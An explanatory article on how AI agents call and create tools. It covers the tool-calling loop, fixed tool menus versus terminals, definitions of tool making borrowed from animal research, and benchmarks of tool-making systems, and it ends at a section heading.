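# Can AI agents create tools and plan hierarchically, or only use the tools they are given?

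## How AI agents use tools, and what the criticism says

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot look up today's weather, edit a file or place an order. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until the task ends. The programs the agent uses to act are its tools. Some fetch information, such as a search engine, and others change something, such as a program that sends email. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, supplies the tools, the instructions, the loop and any memory the agent keeps between steps.

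Critics often argue that agents of this kind only react step by step, using tools that people have given them, whereas real intelligence makes its own tools, plans at several levels of detail and understands the physical world. How much of this is true depends partly on what an agent does when it uses a tool.

### One tool call from start to finish

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a user asking about the weather in Paris. The developer has already defined a tool with a name, `get_weather`, a one-sentence description, and an input schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and the form each must take. The only input here is `location`, a piece of text. The harness puts this definition and the user's question in the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it produces any output. The model therefore receives the tool as a short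 passage of text, which takes up room in the context and which OpenAI bills for like any other input.

The model can now respond in words or produce a tool call, which is a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each input, in this case `{"location": "Paris"}`. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The harness reads the request, runs the weather program and gets back something like `{"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}`. It adds this result to the conversation, with an identifier that links it to the request, and sends the definition, question, request and result back to the model. The model then either writes that it is 25°C in Paris or makes another call. The control loop is only a few lines long. It keeps running tools as long as the model's output ends in a tool request, and stops otherwise.

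The model receives the tool's schema and output, but not the program behind it. Errors come back the same way as results. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a field that marks a result as a failure, so that the model can use the error message to try something different on the next step.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write the loop in symbols, which helps to locate the dispute. The agent has an inventory of tools, *D*. At each step it either finishes with an answer or picks a pair (*d*, *u*), where *d* is a tool from *D* and *u* is a set of inputs that *d* accepts. Running the pair while the environment is in state *s* gives some feedback *f* and a new state *s′*:

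Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s′*)

The next choice depends on past choices and feedback, plus any memory the agent keeps. In the weather example, *D* has one member, *u* is "Paris" and *f* is the temperature. No step in this basic loop adds a member to *D*.

### Fixed menus and terminals

Many agents work from a list of tools that a developer has defined in advance. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives these lists a common form. The harness sends one kind of request to get the list and another to call a tool. The list may change over time, but the specification forbids it to change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection, so calling a tool does not add new ones to the list.

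The alternative is to give the agent a terminal. *Terminal Agents*, a survey by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), defines a terminal as the layer that carries text in and out of a computer and a shell as the program that interprets the commands typed there. The most common shell is bash. An agent can use a shell to read and edit files, install software, contact other machines, and write and run programs. A code interpreter, which runs programs in a language such as Python, serves much the same purpose.

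Suppose the user in the weather example now asks whether Paris is warmer today than its average for this date over the past ten years. An agent with only `get_weather` can't answer, because it has no tool for looking up past weather. An agent with a terminal and an internet connection can write a short program that downloads old records, averages them and prints the difference. In *AI agents that use tools*, Varoquaux (2025) gives an example from an existing product. When asked to solve a complicated equation, Mistral's assistant Le Chat writes a small Python program that calls numerical routines to find the solution.

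*D* has not grown here either, since the shell is one tool on a list that Anthropic offers developers, alongside a text editor and a browser. But the range of *u* has grown, because bash accepts any program the model can write, whereas `get_weather` accepts only the name of a place. Every agent uses only the tools people gave it in the trivial sense that somebody had to provide the shell, so the criticism is interesting only if it means more than that.

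AI agents began using the shell fairly late. Early systems such as TALM and Toolformer taught models to recognise when a task needed an outside program and to format one correct request to it. In 2022 Yao, Zhao and colleagues, in *ReAct*, had a model alternate written thoughts with actions, so that it could use each search result to revise its reasoning and choose the next search. When answering questions, the model had three possible actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, and finish. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, replaced the structured request with Python code, which can loop over many inputs and pass one tool's output to another within a single action. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, a GPT-4 model succeeded 74.4% of the time with code and 53.7% with the next best format, and it took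 fewer turns with code. The best openly available model succeeded only 13.4% of the time with code, so the format helped little when the model could not do the tasks anyway. SWE-agent, also from 2024, gave a model purpose-built commands for searching and editing software projects. By 2025 and 2026, agents in products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI worked mainly in the terminal. Bin and colleagues describe a further shift in which engineers focus on improving the harness itself, including its memory and approval rules.

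Several comparisons from 2026 measure how much the choice between a menu and a terminal matters. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave the same models office tasks on three business platforms. One task was to order an iPad Pro. The agent with an MCP menu found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for placing orders, so it filed a support ticket instead and failed. The terminal agent at first misformatted its request and sent it to addresses that did not exist. It then wrote the request to a temporary file, tried other addresses and completed the order. Success rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models tested, were as follows.

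| Platform | Tools on the menu | Success with the menu | Success with a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 11.5% | 73.6% |
| GitLab | 81 | 45.2% | 76.5% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 55.6% | 67.6% |

The shortest tool menu came closest to matching the terminal. Its seven general tools could create, read, update and delete records of any type, while the long menus consisted of narrow operations that left gaps in what an agent could do. Bechard and colleagues say that their result is limited to the menus they tested, which they used as they were without adding tools, and that MCP itself does not limit how general a tool can be.

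In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tools specifically for TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with 174 tasks, but Claude Opus 4.8 did better with bash alone, scoring 69.4% against 44.9% with the tools. On APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, the gap was much smaller, at 48.5% with bash against 41.1% with tools. They also tested a halfway arrangement, in which the model writes programs that can act only through the tools provided. This lets the agent use loops and combine tools, but doesn't give it access to anything new. Opus 4.8 scored 52.9% on TheAgentCompany and 40.1% on APEX-Agents, in both cases closer to its score with the tools alone than to its score with bash. That suggests bash's advantage comes largely from what it gives the agent access to, and less from the ability to combine steps. However, about a third of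 the calls in the halfway arrangement failed on TheAgentCompany, which is unusually high and may account for part of the shortfall.

Some of any such gap may come from how the operations are presented rather than from what the agent can do with them. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave agents exactly the same operations in two forms, as named tools in the MCP style and as typed commands. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, scored 20.1% with named tools and 56.7% with commands in a text-based household game. In a simulated web shop, it did better with named tools, scoring 64.4% against 59.5% with commands. Larger models may be less sensitive to presentation, but a difference of a few points between named tools and a shell is weak evidence about what either lets an agent do.

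Developers have reasons to keep menus anyway. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a command line grants full capability by default, while an MCP menu exposes only declared operations, which makes it easier to control and record who does what. Mak and colleagues recommend bash where a company can isolate the machine it runs on, and programs limited to a menu where security or legal rules require a fixed list.

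The same model can therefore appear able or unable to create tools, depending on its harness. If it has only a fixed menu of tools, it cannot add one, however capable it is, because the developer has not allowed it to. If it has a terminal, it routinely writes new programs. The debate is then about whether a program that runs once and disappears counts as a tool, whether the agent would have written it without being told to, and whether the agent keeps and reuses it.

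The phrase "step by step" is also misleading, because one tool call can contain many operations. In the tests by Mak and colleagues, the median bash call on TheAgentCompany contained four commands, and 94% of calls combined operations in some way. When an agent writes a loop over two hundred files, the harness counts one step, but the agent has decided in advance what happens to every file. Counting tool calls cannot show whether that amounts to planning.

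### The criticism in four parts

Critics usually present their complaint as one thought. It contains at least four claims:

1. Agents do not create tools.
2. Agents do not plan hierarchically.
3. Agents lack physical reasoning.
4. Intelligence requires tool creation, hierarchical planning and physical reasoning.

A version of the first claim appears in *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of agents in industry. It describes agents at an intermediate stage of development as still "tool users", able to choose among tools but limited to a predefined library. The survey places tool creation at a later stage, so it does not treat the limit as permanent. Critics who do are making a stronger claim. Saying that agents cannot make tools is also different from saying that they do not make them unless asked, and an experiment that instructs an agent to write a tool tests only the first claim.

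Hierarchical planning means planning in coarse steps first and then working out each one in finer steps. For example, someone arranging a trip to Paris settles the dates and the train before thinking about how to get to the station. The second claim is that agents don't plan this way and are merely "reactive", choosing each action from what they have seen so far without comparing possible futures. Varoquaux uses "planning" more loosely, to mean breaking a task into sub-tasks, and says that current systems learn to do this by trial and error. He and the critics could both be right, since a system may produce a list of sub-tasks without comparing it with another list.

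The third claim concerns objects, forces and materials, such as what will tip over, what will bend and what could serve as a lever. Yann LeCun, the computer scientist most closely associated with this line of criticism, told an audience in April 2026 that current systems "are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, 2026). Tests of software agents provide little evidence about this claim, because a task such as ordering an iPad through a terminal doesn't require knowing what an iPad weighs.

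Each of the first three claims can be true while the others are false. A route planner that chooses motorways first and side streets afterwards plans at two levels but has never made a tool. An agent could write a working program for every task without planning beyond the next command. A robot could handle unfamiliar objects skilfully with no layered plan and no tools beyond its own gripper. Evidence on one claim therefore does not settle another. For example, showing that agents are poor at physical reasoning does not establish whether they create tools.

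Unlike the first three claims, the fourth is about intelligence in general, so no test of an agent could establish it, and a new model or harness could not change whether it is true. The criticism depends mostly on this claim. If intelligence requires all three abilities, an agent that lacks any one of them is not intelligent, so a critic needs only one of the first three claims to be true. If the fourth claim is false, the first three could all be true and show only that agents do some things badly. Even if the fourth claim is true, an agent with all three abilities would not necessarily be intelligent, because the claim does not say that those abilities are enough.

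## What counts as creating a tool

Researchers who study animals have argued for decades over what counts as a tool, and their debate covers most of the distinctions that matter for software agents. In the definition they cite most often, from Benjamin Beck's 1980 book *Animal Tool Behavior*, an animal uses a tool when it employs a loose external object to more efficiently change the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or itself. The animal must also hold or carry the tool during or just before use and be responsible for orienting it properly. A vulture that cracks an egg by dropping a stone on it is therefore using a tool, but a rat that presses a lever for food is not, because the lever is fixed to the cage.

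In *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, St. Amant and Horton (2007) pointed out cases that Beck's definition handles badly. Suppose a bird lifts a bucket out of a tube with a hook. If the hook is loose, the bird is using a tool. If the hook hangs on a string tied to the tube, Beck's wording excludes it, although the bird does much the same thing. A gorilla testing the depth of a river with a stick is also an awkward case, because the stick doesn't change the river. St. Amant and Horton therefore define tool use as exerting control over "a freely manipulable external object" in order to do one of two things. The user either alters the physical properties of a target by a dynamic mechanical interaction, such as striking or levering, or mediates the flow of information between itself and its environment or other organisms. In a 2012 post for Oxford University Press, St. Amant conceded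 that some of the new definition's terms are hard to define precisely, and asked whether wasps have "goals".

In the 2011 edition of *Animal Tool Behavior*, Shumaker, Walkup and Beck changed Beck's definition to include attached objects that the user can manipulate. St. Amant wrote for Oxford University Press that their definition supersedes his, but the field has not agreed on one. In *A Tool for Every Job*, Crain, Giray and Abramson (2013) broke ten published definitions into 19 criteria and found none that all ten shared.

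These definitions all concern tool use, but making a tool is a separate act, which St. Amant and Horton describe as fashioning or modifying objects so that they work better as tools. Their example is a chimpanzee that throws a stone against a hard surface to knock off flakes. The stone is the target during the throw and becomes a tool only when the chimpanzee later uses it. Haslam, in *Tools of the Wild*, describes ants that both use and make tools. They soak up liquid food with a piece of leaf or soil and carry it home, and if they can't find a piece of the right size, they make one from a larger piece. Picking up a ready piece is only use, but cutting one down modifies it, which is the simplest kind of manufacture. *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Generation of Novel Ideas in Middle Childhood* lists four ways of making a new tool: detaching a part, subtracting material, reshaping, and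 adding or combining.

### What carries over to software

Two requirements carry over easily to AI agents. First, a tool must be external, which rules out an animal's claws and whatever a model works out in its own text. Second, tool use must involve a user, a tool and a target. *Tool Use Beyond Humans* (Dani and Ramsey, 2025) traces this second requirement through the older definitions. A climber who grips a rock isn't using a tool, because there is no target for the rock to act on.

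This three-part pattern helps classify the many programs that coding agents write. If a user asks an agent for a website, the website is the target, even though it is a new program the agent wrote. If the agent then writes a second program to check the website's links, that program is a tool. An agent can therefore write thousands of lines of code without making a tool for itself.

Information matters more in software tool use than in animal tool use because so many software tools only look things up. A call to `get_weather`, for example, retrieves the weather in Paris without changing anything there. Beck's definition could cover such a call only if the agent's own knowledge counts as part of its "condition". Dani and Ramsey report that Shumaker and colleagues considered adding a sentence to say that it does, but decided the definition did not need it. St. Amant and Horton's wording covers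 such calls directly.

Holding and carrying have no obvious equivalent in software. But St. Amant and Horton suggest that Beck's requirement that a tool be unattached is a proxy for how much control the user has over it. In software, that control is how far the caller can vary what a program does. By this measure, `get_weather` is close to the rat's lever, while a shell is closer to a loose stick. Identifying the goal is easier than it is with wasps, because a user normally states the agent's task. An observer can then judge whether a program serves that task without deciding whether the agent wants anything.

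### The programs available at each step

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CUAWright*, give a compact way to record what an agent has made. CUAWright is a harness in which the agent acts only through terminal commands and has a workspace, a part of the file system where it can save whatever it likes. They write the programs available at step *t* as

`P_t = P_env ∪ P_agent(w_t)`

Here `P_env` is the set of programs the environment supplied at the start, `w_t` is the state of the workspace at step *t*, and `P_agent(w_t)` is the set of runnable programs the agent has written there. The symbol ∪ joins the two sets. `P_agent` starts empty if the workspace does, grows when the agent saves a working program, and shrinks when the agent deletes one.

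In one example, an agent had to file an expense claim using receipts from an email inbox and charges from a bank account. It wrote an 18-line program, `mail_open_info.py`, that opens an email by its subject and prints the contents, and a 12-line program, `vault_search.py`, that searches the bank's transactions. It then ran the two programs 13 times in all, with a different email or charge each time. The terminal was still the only tool the developer had provided, but the agent could now use it to run two new programs.

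The notation doesn't distinguish a program that the agent runs once from one that it runs fifty times, and it doesn't record whether anyone told the agent to write the program. It also describes only one task, so it doesn't show whether the next task starts with the same workspace.

### Degrees of tool creation

Dani and Ramsey describe a growing complaint that "tool use" covers such varied behaviour that knowing an animal uses tools tells us little else about it. "Tool creation" could become just as uninformative if it covers everything from a single command to a new scientific instrument. The degrees below distinguish cases that people tend to group together, using examples that extend the earlier one about the weather in Paris.

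| Degree | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calling | Runs a tool that people supplied | Asks `get_weather` for the temperature in Paris |
| Chaining | Passes the output of one supplied tool to another | Looks up the temperature, then sends it with an email tool |
| Scripting | Writes a program for one use | Downloads ten years of Paris records and compares today with their average |
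| Packaging | Gives the program inputs, so that it works on new cases | Rewrites the same program to accept any city and date |
| Noticing | Decides without a prompt that a tool is worth making | Receives a request for a report on forty cities and writes the program before starting |
| Keeping | Stores the tool for other tasks | Finds and runs the program a month later for another user |
| Extending | Makes something that brings new measurements or actions within reach | Works out an old weather station's undocumented file format and writes a decoder for its records |

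Calling, chaining, scripting and packaging form a sequence in which each step requires a little more than the one before. Packaging also lets an agent treat many small steps as one, which planning researchers call a macro-action. Noticing, keeping and extending don't continue the sequence, because each can occur without the others. An agent may keep a tool that a user told it to write, or notice that it needs a tool, write one and discard it after one use. The decoder in the table would extend what the agent can read even if a user had suggested it and it ran only once.

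Researchers disagree about where creation begins. Lu and colleagues count a program as part of the agent's set of tools as soon as the agent can run it from the workspace. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse*, set a stricter standard. They regard code written for a single problem as a limitation of earlier systems, and their agent becomes a "creator" by adding tested tools to a lasting library. In their notation, creating a tool is a separate action from choosing a core tool or a previously created one, and the system triggers it when a search of both collections finds nothing suitable. The harness therefore handles keeping tools and part of noticing that one is needed, because it already specifies what the agent should do when a tool is missing.

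An agent can reasonably be said to create a tool when it makes a callable program or object that was not available when the task began. Even a crude saved script counts. By this standard, agents with a terminal do create tools. Critics who know this but still say agents don't create tools must mean that agents fail to notice when they need a new tool, to keep the tools they make, or to extend them.

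Noticing is the easiest of these to overlook because most experiments remove the need for it. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) observe in *Lomekwi* that earlier studies gave the model either the tool or instructions for making it. They define recognition as the probability that an agent builds a tool, given that it holds the parts. This isolates the decision to build. However, the researchers designed the tool in advance, so an agent can score well without inventing a design.

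Extending is the hardest degree to define. Haslam proposes that tools in general are "enabling objects" because they let their user act in new ways. Taken broadly, that describes `get_weather` as well as a telescope. The degree is useful only if we compare what the agent could measure or do before it made the tool with what it can measure or do now.

### Is a script only a combination of given parts?

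A critic can object that none of this is really creation. A terminal already runs any program the agent can type, so the agent could do whatever a saved script does by typing out the full text each time with new values. On this view, the script only rearranges parts that people supplied and adds nothing to what the agent can do. Lu and colleagues' mathematics supports the critic's premise, since the set of possible terminal actions stays fixed while the set of programs grows.

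A tool changes what its user can get done with limited steps, text or money. A script that an agent writes can therefore count as a tool, even though it doesn't expand what the agent can express in principle. Every program is a sequence of instructions that the processor could already carry out, so if tools had to expand what is possible in principle, no human programmer would ever have made one.

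In another of Lu and colleagues' examples, an agent had to track down an abnormal cloud-computing bill and fix the cause in a simulated web console. It wrote a 37-line program that finds a button by its name and clicks it, on top of a 115-line helper program. After the first run, it called the clicking program 15 more times, using a single line each time. Writing both programs once and calling them took fewer than 200 lines, while typing them out in full for all 16 uses would have taken about 2,400. An agent might well have found a shorter approach than either. Still, saving a program matters because every extra line adds to the cost of running the model and gives it another chance to make a mistake.

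Klein-Seetharaman (2026), in *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions*, describes a game that allows an exact comparison. The agent must open *n* locked doors. Each time it examines a door, it receives the key to a door chosen at random, and the keys can repeat. When *k* keys are still missing, the chance of getting a new one is *k*/*n*, so finding one takes *n*/*k* attempts on average. Adding these up from *k* = *n* down to *k* = 1, and counting one action to open each door, gives an expected total of

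*n*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) + *n*

For eight doors, this takes about 30 actions. The agent can also combine two parts it picks up along the way into a machine that produces the right key for any door. Once it has the parts, it needs one action to build the machine and two per door, so *n* doors take 2*n* + 1 actions, or 17 for eight doors.

Both routes always remain possible, but the difference in the number of actions they take grows quickly as doors are added. With 50 doors, the same formulas give about 275 actions without the machine and 101 with it, so an agent limited to 150 actions would almost never finish without the machine. Klein-Seetharaman notes that the limit also matters because, with unlimited actions, even an agent that combined parts at random would eventually build the machine, and we would learn little about the agent from its having done so.

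Human toolmakers also start from given materials. *Building a bridge* recounts that people making stone tools at least 2.6 million years ago had to bring together a hammerstone and suitable lumps of stone to produce a cutting edge. They did not make the stone or give it its tendency to break into sharp flakes. Animal researchers do not treat combining parts as a lesser achievement either. *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* describes joining separate parts into one firm tool as a particularly rare form of manufacture. Combining given parts is therefore not enough to rule out creation, because that would exclude the clearest cases of it.

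The critic still has a fair point that shell commands are easier to combine than physical materials. People designed the commands to work together, so almost any program can read another's text output. Stone wasn't designed for making knives, and a toolmaker who strikes it at the wrong angle ruins it. This difference is a reason to doubt that success in a terminal predicts success with physical materials, but not to deny that the agent has made a tool in the terminal.

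The objection also clarifies what "extending" means in software. A program can't expand what a computer is able to calculate in principle, but it can produce a result within the time and money available, or let the agent use a data source it had no practical way to read. Anything beyond that, such as a new sensor or permission to enter a closed system, has to come from outside the terminal.

### Three borderline cases

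Suppose an agent wants to know which errors occur most often in a program's log, and types this command:

`grep ERROR server.log | sort | uniq -c | sort -nr`

Each vertical bar passes the output of one program to the next. The command picks out the lines that contain "ERROR", groups identical ones, counts them and puts the most frequent first. The agent has chained supplied tools but saved nothing, so it has the same set of programs as before. If it saves the command in a file and replaces `server.log` with an input, it has packaged a tool, even though the logic is the same.

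Someone interested in ingenuity could reasonably say that this definition puts too much weight on saving a file, because the agent did the clever part when it put the commands together. A similar dispute exists about animals. Beck counts a chimpanzee that stacks two boxes to reach fruit as a tool user, but St. Amant and Horton do not, because neither stacking nor climbing is tool use on its own. For agents, saving matters if the question is whether the agent has something it can call again, and matters much less if the question is how well it solves problems.

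An agent may also reproduce a script from its training data. Many small programs, such as one that removes duplicate entries from a list, appear often in public code. When an agent writes out one of these, saves it and gives it inputs, it reaches the degree of packaging. The script's origin affects whether the agent has invented anything, but not what the tool does. *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge* distinguishes making a tool after a demonstration, which children can do from about age three, from making one spontaneously, which they can do from about age five. Reproducing a memorised script is closer to making a tool after a demonstration.

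Reusing a known design can still be inventive. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* counts manufacture as innovative if the animal makes an old tool from a new material, changes an old type of tool for a new purpose or invents a new type. An agent that adapts a familiar deduplication script to find forged invoices could meet the second condition. It could also deserve credit for noticing that the script suited the job.

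An observer can rarely tell how much of a script the model has remembered. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues point to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft using a language model that already knew the basics of the game from its training. In their own tests, they replace the names of the parts with arbitrary labels and draw new labels for every attempt, so remembered associations help little. This guards against recall better than inspecting the finished program does, but it makes the task less like ordinary programming, where knowing what others have written is part of the skill.

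The last case is a wrapper, a short program that makes someone else's library (a collection of ready-made code) simpler to use. The 12-line bank search in the expense task is similar. It types a query into the bank's own search page and prints the matching rows, so the bank's software does nearly all the work. The agent has still packaged a tool, because it can now search for any charge with one line. Whether the wrapper extends the agent's abilities depends on what the agent could manage without it. Here the agent could have typed each search into the page itself, so the wrapper is mostly a convenience. A wrapper that let it check 100,000 charges overnight would more clearly extend what it can do.

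Writing a program that relies on someone else's library still seems to count as making a tool. Most professional software is a thin layer over other people's libraries, and few would say that its developers have made nothing. Some people will still feel that the credit belongs to whoever wrote the library. Animal researchers have disagreed about a similar intuition. Shumaker and colleagues class hunting with a bow as tool use but treat a rifle as a "construction", the category that includes nests, partly because the shooter does not directly handle the bullet. Dani and Ramsey object that shooting an animal with a rifle is much closer to spearing it than to building a nest. How much of a mechanism the user handles directly seems a poor guide to whether it is a tool, and how much of it the maker built from scratch seems not much better.

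## Writing a working tool on request

A user of the weather agent might say, "Make me a tool that compares today's temperature in any city with its average for this date." Turning that request into a tool the agent can call usually takes seven steps, although systems divide them differently and some skip a few.

1. **State the need.** The agent writes down what the tool must do, in this case compare one temperature with an average of past ones.
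2. **Design the interface.** It picks a name, such as `compare_with_average`, and the inputs, perhaps a city and a number of years.
3. **Write the code.**
4. **Generate tests.** Each test pairs some inputs with the result the tool ought to give. A careful agent includes awkward inputs, such as a misspelt city or 29 February, which has records only in leap years.
5. **Run the tool on the tests,** preferably in an isolated environment where a faulty program can't damage anything else.
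6. **Repair.** The agent reads the errors, changes the code and runs it again, normally up to a fixed number of attempts.
7. **Register the tool.** The harness adds it to the list of tools that the agent can call.

Testing is the weak point. If the agent misreads the request and averages the whole year instead of one date, it may write the same mistake into both the code and the tests, so the tests pass even though the tool is wrong. How well a tool-making system works therefore depends a good deal on where it gets the correct answers for its tests.

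### An expensive maker and a cheap user

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early version, used one model to make tools and another to use them. GPT-4, then a strong and expensive model, made the tools for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was weaker and much cheaper. For each of six types of task, GPT-4 received three solved examples and wrote a Python function to solve them. If the function crashed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again, up to three times. It then turned three more solved examples into tests, which also showed how to turn a question into a function call. The harness passed the function and these examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

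For a task that gives clues about the order of five objects, GPT-4 wrote a function that tries every possible order and keeps the one that fits all the clues. GPT-3.5 Turbo then only had to translate each clue into an input, and its accuracy rose from 66.4% to 79.7%. Its accuracy at finding a meeting time that suits everyone rose from 18.9% to 100% with a tool, compared with 55.6% for GPT-4 without one. A call to GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it made sense to use GPT-4 once to write the tool and the cheaper model for the rest. Giving GPT-3.5 Turbo a written example of GPT-4's reasoning instead of a function worked much less well, with an accuracy of 36.8% on the ordering task.

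GPT-4 wrote a working ordering tool in three of five attempts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in all five. On hard tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed mainly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen. Testing and repair helped little for either model. Cai and colleagues saw the tool-making model use error messages to correct a mistake in only 2 of 60 trials, and during testing their system let it correct the calls to the function but not the function itself.

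The tasks were also easy in that all the questions in a task needed the same single tool, as the survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) points out. CREATOR, another system from 2023, took on harder problems in mathematics and tables. *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) lists its four phases as creation, decision, execution and reflection. However, CREATOR made a new tool for each problem, and many of the tools repeated one another. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, came out in the same month and wrote new skills as programs while it pursued a series of goals in the game. These systems showed that a language model could write a usable tool, but they gave little idea of how reliably it could do so from a vague request.

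### Building from a vague request

Three solved examples tell a model a lot about the tool it should write. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models no such examples. They collected 86 working MCP servers from the web, with 508 tools in total. Each server is a program that offers a set of related tools. A model receives only a description of the need in ordinary language. It must decide which tools would meet that need, design their interfaces and write a server that runs them.

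Xia and colleagues write the process as two predictions. If *x* is the request, *s* the set of interfaces and *e* the working program, the probability that a model produces a particular pair is

*P*(*s*, *e* | *x*) = *P*(*s* | *x*) · *P*(*e* | *s*)

The second factor contains *s* but not *x*, because the model writes the program to fit the interface. For example, if the request is for a service that answers questions about past weather and the model designs a tool that accepts a city but no date, users can't ask about a particular day, even if the code implements that interface perfectly.

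Xia and colleagues first check whether the server starts and lists its tools in the right format, and how closely the tools' interfaces match the original ones. They then use 9,441 unit tests, which are small checks on single tools, to measure whether the tools give correct results. A strict score also requires correct handling of invalid and borderline inputs. Lastly, a fixed agent running Qwen3-14B attempts realistic tasks with the new tools. Another model judges its answers, and the researchers compare the agent's success with its success using the original tools.

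They ran each model in two ways. In the first, it wrote everything in a single pass without running any of it. In the second, it had up to ten steps in which it could run and fix its code. Each cell below gives the single-pass score, then the score with repair, in per cent.

| Model | Server starts | Interface match | Ordinary tests | Strict tests | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9 → 94.1 | 68.8 → 86.7 | 28.1 → 42.1 | 16.1 → 24.6 | 37.2 → 60.4 |
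| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 → 97.7 | 11.6 → 91.2 | 8.4 → 44.8 | 3.7 → 25.5 | 10.3 → 58.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 37.2 → 97.6 | 34.2 → 89.8 | 14.4 → 38.9 | 8.7 → 23.5 | 21.5 → 58.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.2 → 96.4 | 1.2 → 82.1 | 0.7 → 34.2 | 0.0 → 18.0 | 1.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 → 32.6 | 0.0 → 28.5 | 0.0 → 12.7 | 0.0 → 5.8 | 0.0 → 18.1 |

In the single-pass results, Gemini 3 Flash produced a correctly formatted list of tools 87.2% of the time, but only 14% of its servers started. An agent cannot call tools on a server that isn't running, so a small error such as a missing import lowers the model's score on every later measure, even if the rest of the code is good.

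Most of these slips must have been easy to fix, since nearly all of Gemini's servers started once it could run them. An agent with a terminal would normally run its code, so the single-pass scores are a poor guide to how such agents perform. Repair improved correctness much less, and even the best model passed only about a quarter of the strict tests. A plausible reason is that a wrong answer looks much like a right one and, unlike a crash, produces no error message.

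With GPT-5.1's tools, 60.4% of tasks succeeded, although only 24.6% of the tools passed the strict tests. The tasks use three tools on average and probably don't involve many borderline inputs, so a faulty tool can still work. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both date from late 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

### Tools from existing code and written procedures

Models do better when given something more definite to work from. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolMaker, a system built with GPT-4o that turns the code scientists publish with their papers into tools an agent can call. ToolMaker needs a one-sentence description of the task, a link to the code, and a list of inputs with an example value for each.

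ToolMaker first installs the scientists' software and its dependencies, and saves a snapshot. It then explores the code and writes a plan, followed by a Python function. It runs the function on the example and judges whether the output looks plausible, since it doesn't have the correct answer. If something has gone wrong, it inspects the leftover files to find the cause, restores the snapshot and rewrites the function. It carries forward only a summary of each failed attempt, so that old error messages don't fill the context.

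On a benchmark of 15 tasks, mostly medical, ToolMaker wrote 12 tools that passed every hidden test. OpenHands, a general coding agent with the same model and similar instructions, wrote 3. Seven of OpenHands' 15 attempts failed because the installation script crashed. ToolMaker averaged 21.8 actions and $0.94 per tool, against 7.5 actions and $0.15 for OpenHands, and the extra work may explain some of its advantage. One of ToolMaker's tools had to train a program to predict a biological marker from tissue images. After several failures, ToolMaker worked out that it had to extract numerical features from the images before training. The finished tool took nine rounds of repair.

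ToolMaker still depended heavily on the example. A tool for analysing protein sequences failed on a sequence containing a masking symbol that wasn't in the example. When Wölflein and colleagues added the symbol to the example and started again, the new tool passed. They had also chosen only software that they could install themselves, which is often not possible with published scientific code.

*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system at Amazon, an agent that diagnoses alarms at warehouse loading docks. It starts from written instructions for staff, which form a decision tree with 44 checks, such as whether an error rate has crossed a threshold. An earlier version wrote new code for every check each time an alarm went off. Now a separate system turns each check into a tool in advance.

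To make a tool, one agent carries out the check on three past cases, using the company's real data source. This produces a record of working queries, field names and typical values, which the written instructions don't mention. A second model writes the tool from the instructions and this record. The system tests the tool on 100 to 200 past cases with known answers. A model diagnoses the failures and the second model rewrites the code, for up to three rounds.

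Kujanpää and colleagues count a tool as correct only if it gets every case in a separate set right. With GLM-4.7 as the tool-maker, the instructions alone produced a correct tool 75.7% of the time. This rose to 84.9% with the record, 89.3% with the repair loop, and 94.5% with both. Four checks accounted for almost all the remaining errors. Three involved unusual data, such as negative denominators, that neither the instructions nor the practice cases covered. The instruction for the fourth didn't make clear what period to average over. In a trial with Claude Opus 4.6, adding practice cases for the unusual data brought the figure to 96.6%, and rewriting the ambiguous instruction brought it to 99.9%. The remaining difficulty was mostly in specifying exactly what the tool should do, as it was for ToolMaker's protein tool.

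The agent has used its tools on more than 5,000 real alarms. When tools replaced freshly written code, the median time to handle an alarm fell by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. These are a company's own figures for one application. Staff still write the procedure and approve each tool before the agent uses it.

A tool can also fail after it has passed its tests. One of Amazon's data sources began, without warning, to report 75% as 0.75 instead of 75. A separate agent reviewing the tools' logs spotted the change. The system can then generate and test a new version of the tool, which staff review before it goes into use. An agent that wrote new code for every alarm might have adapted to the change without anyone noticing.

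### Training a model to make tools

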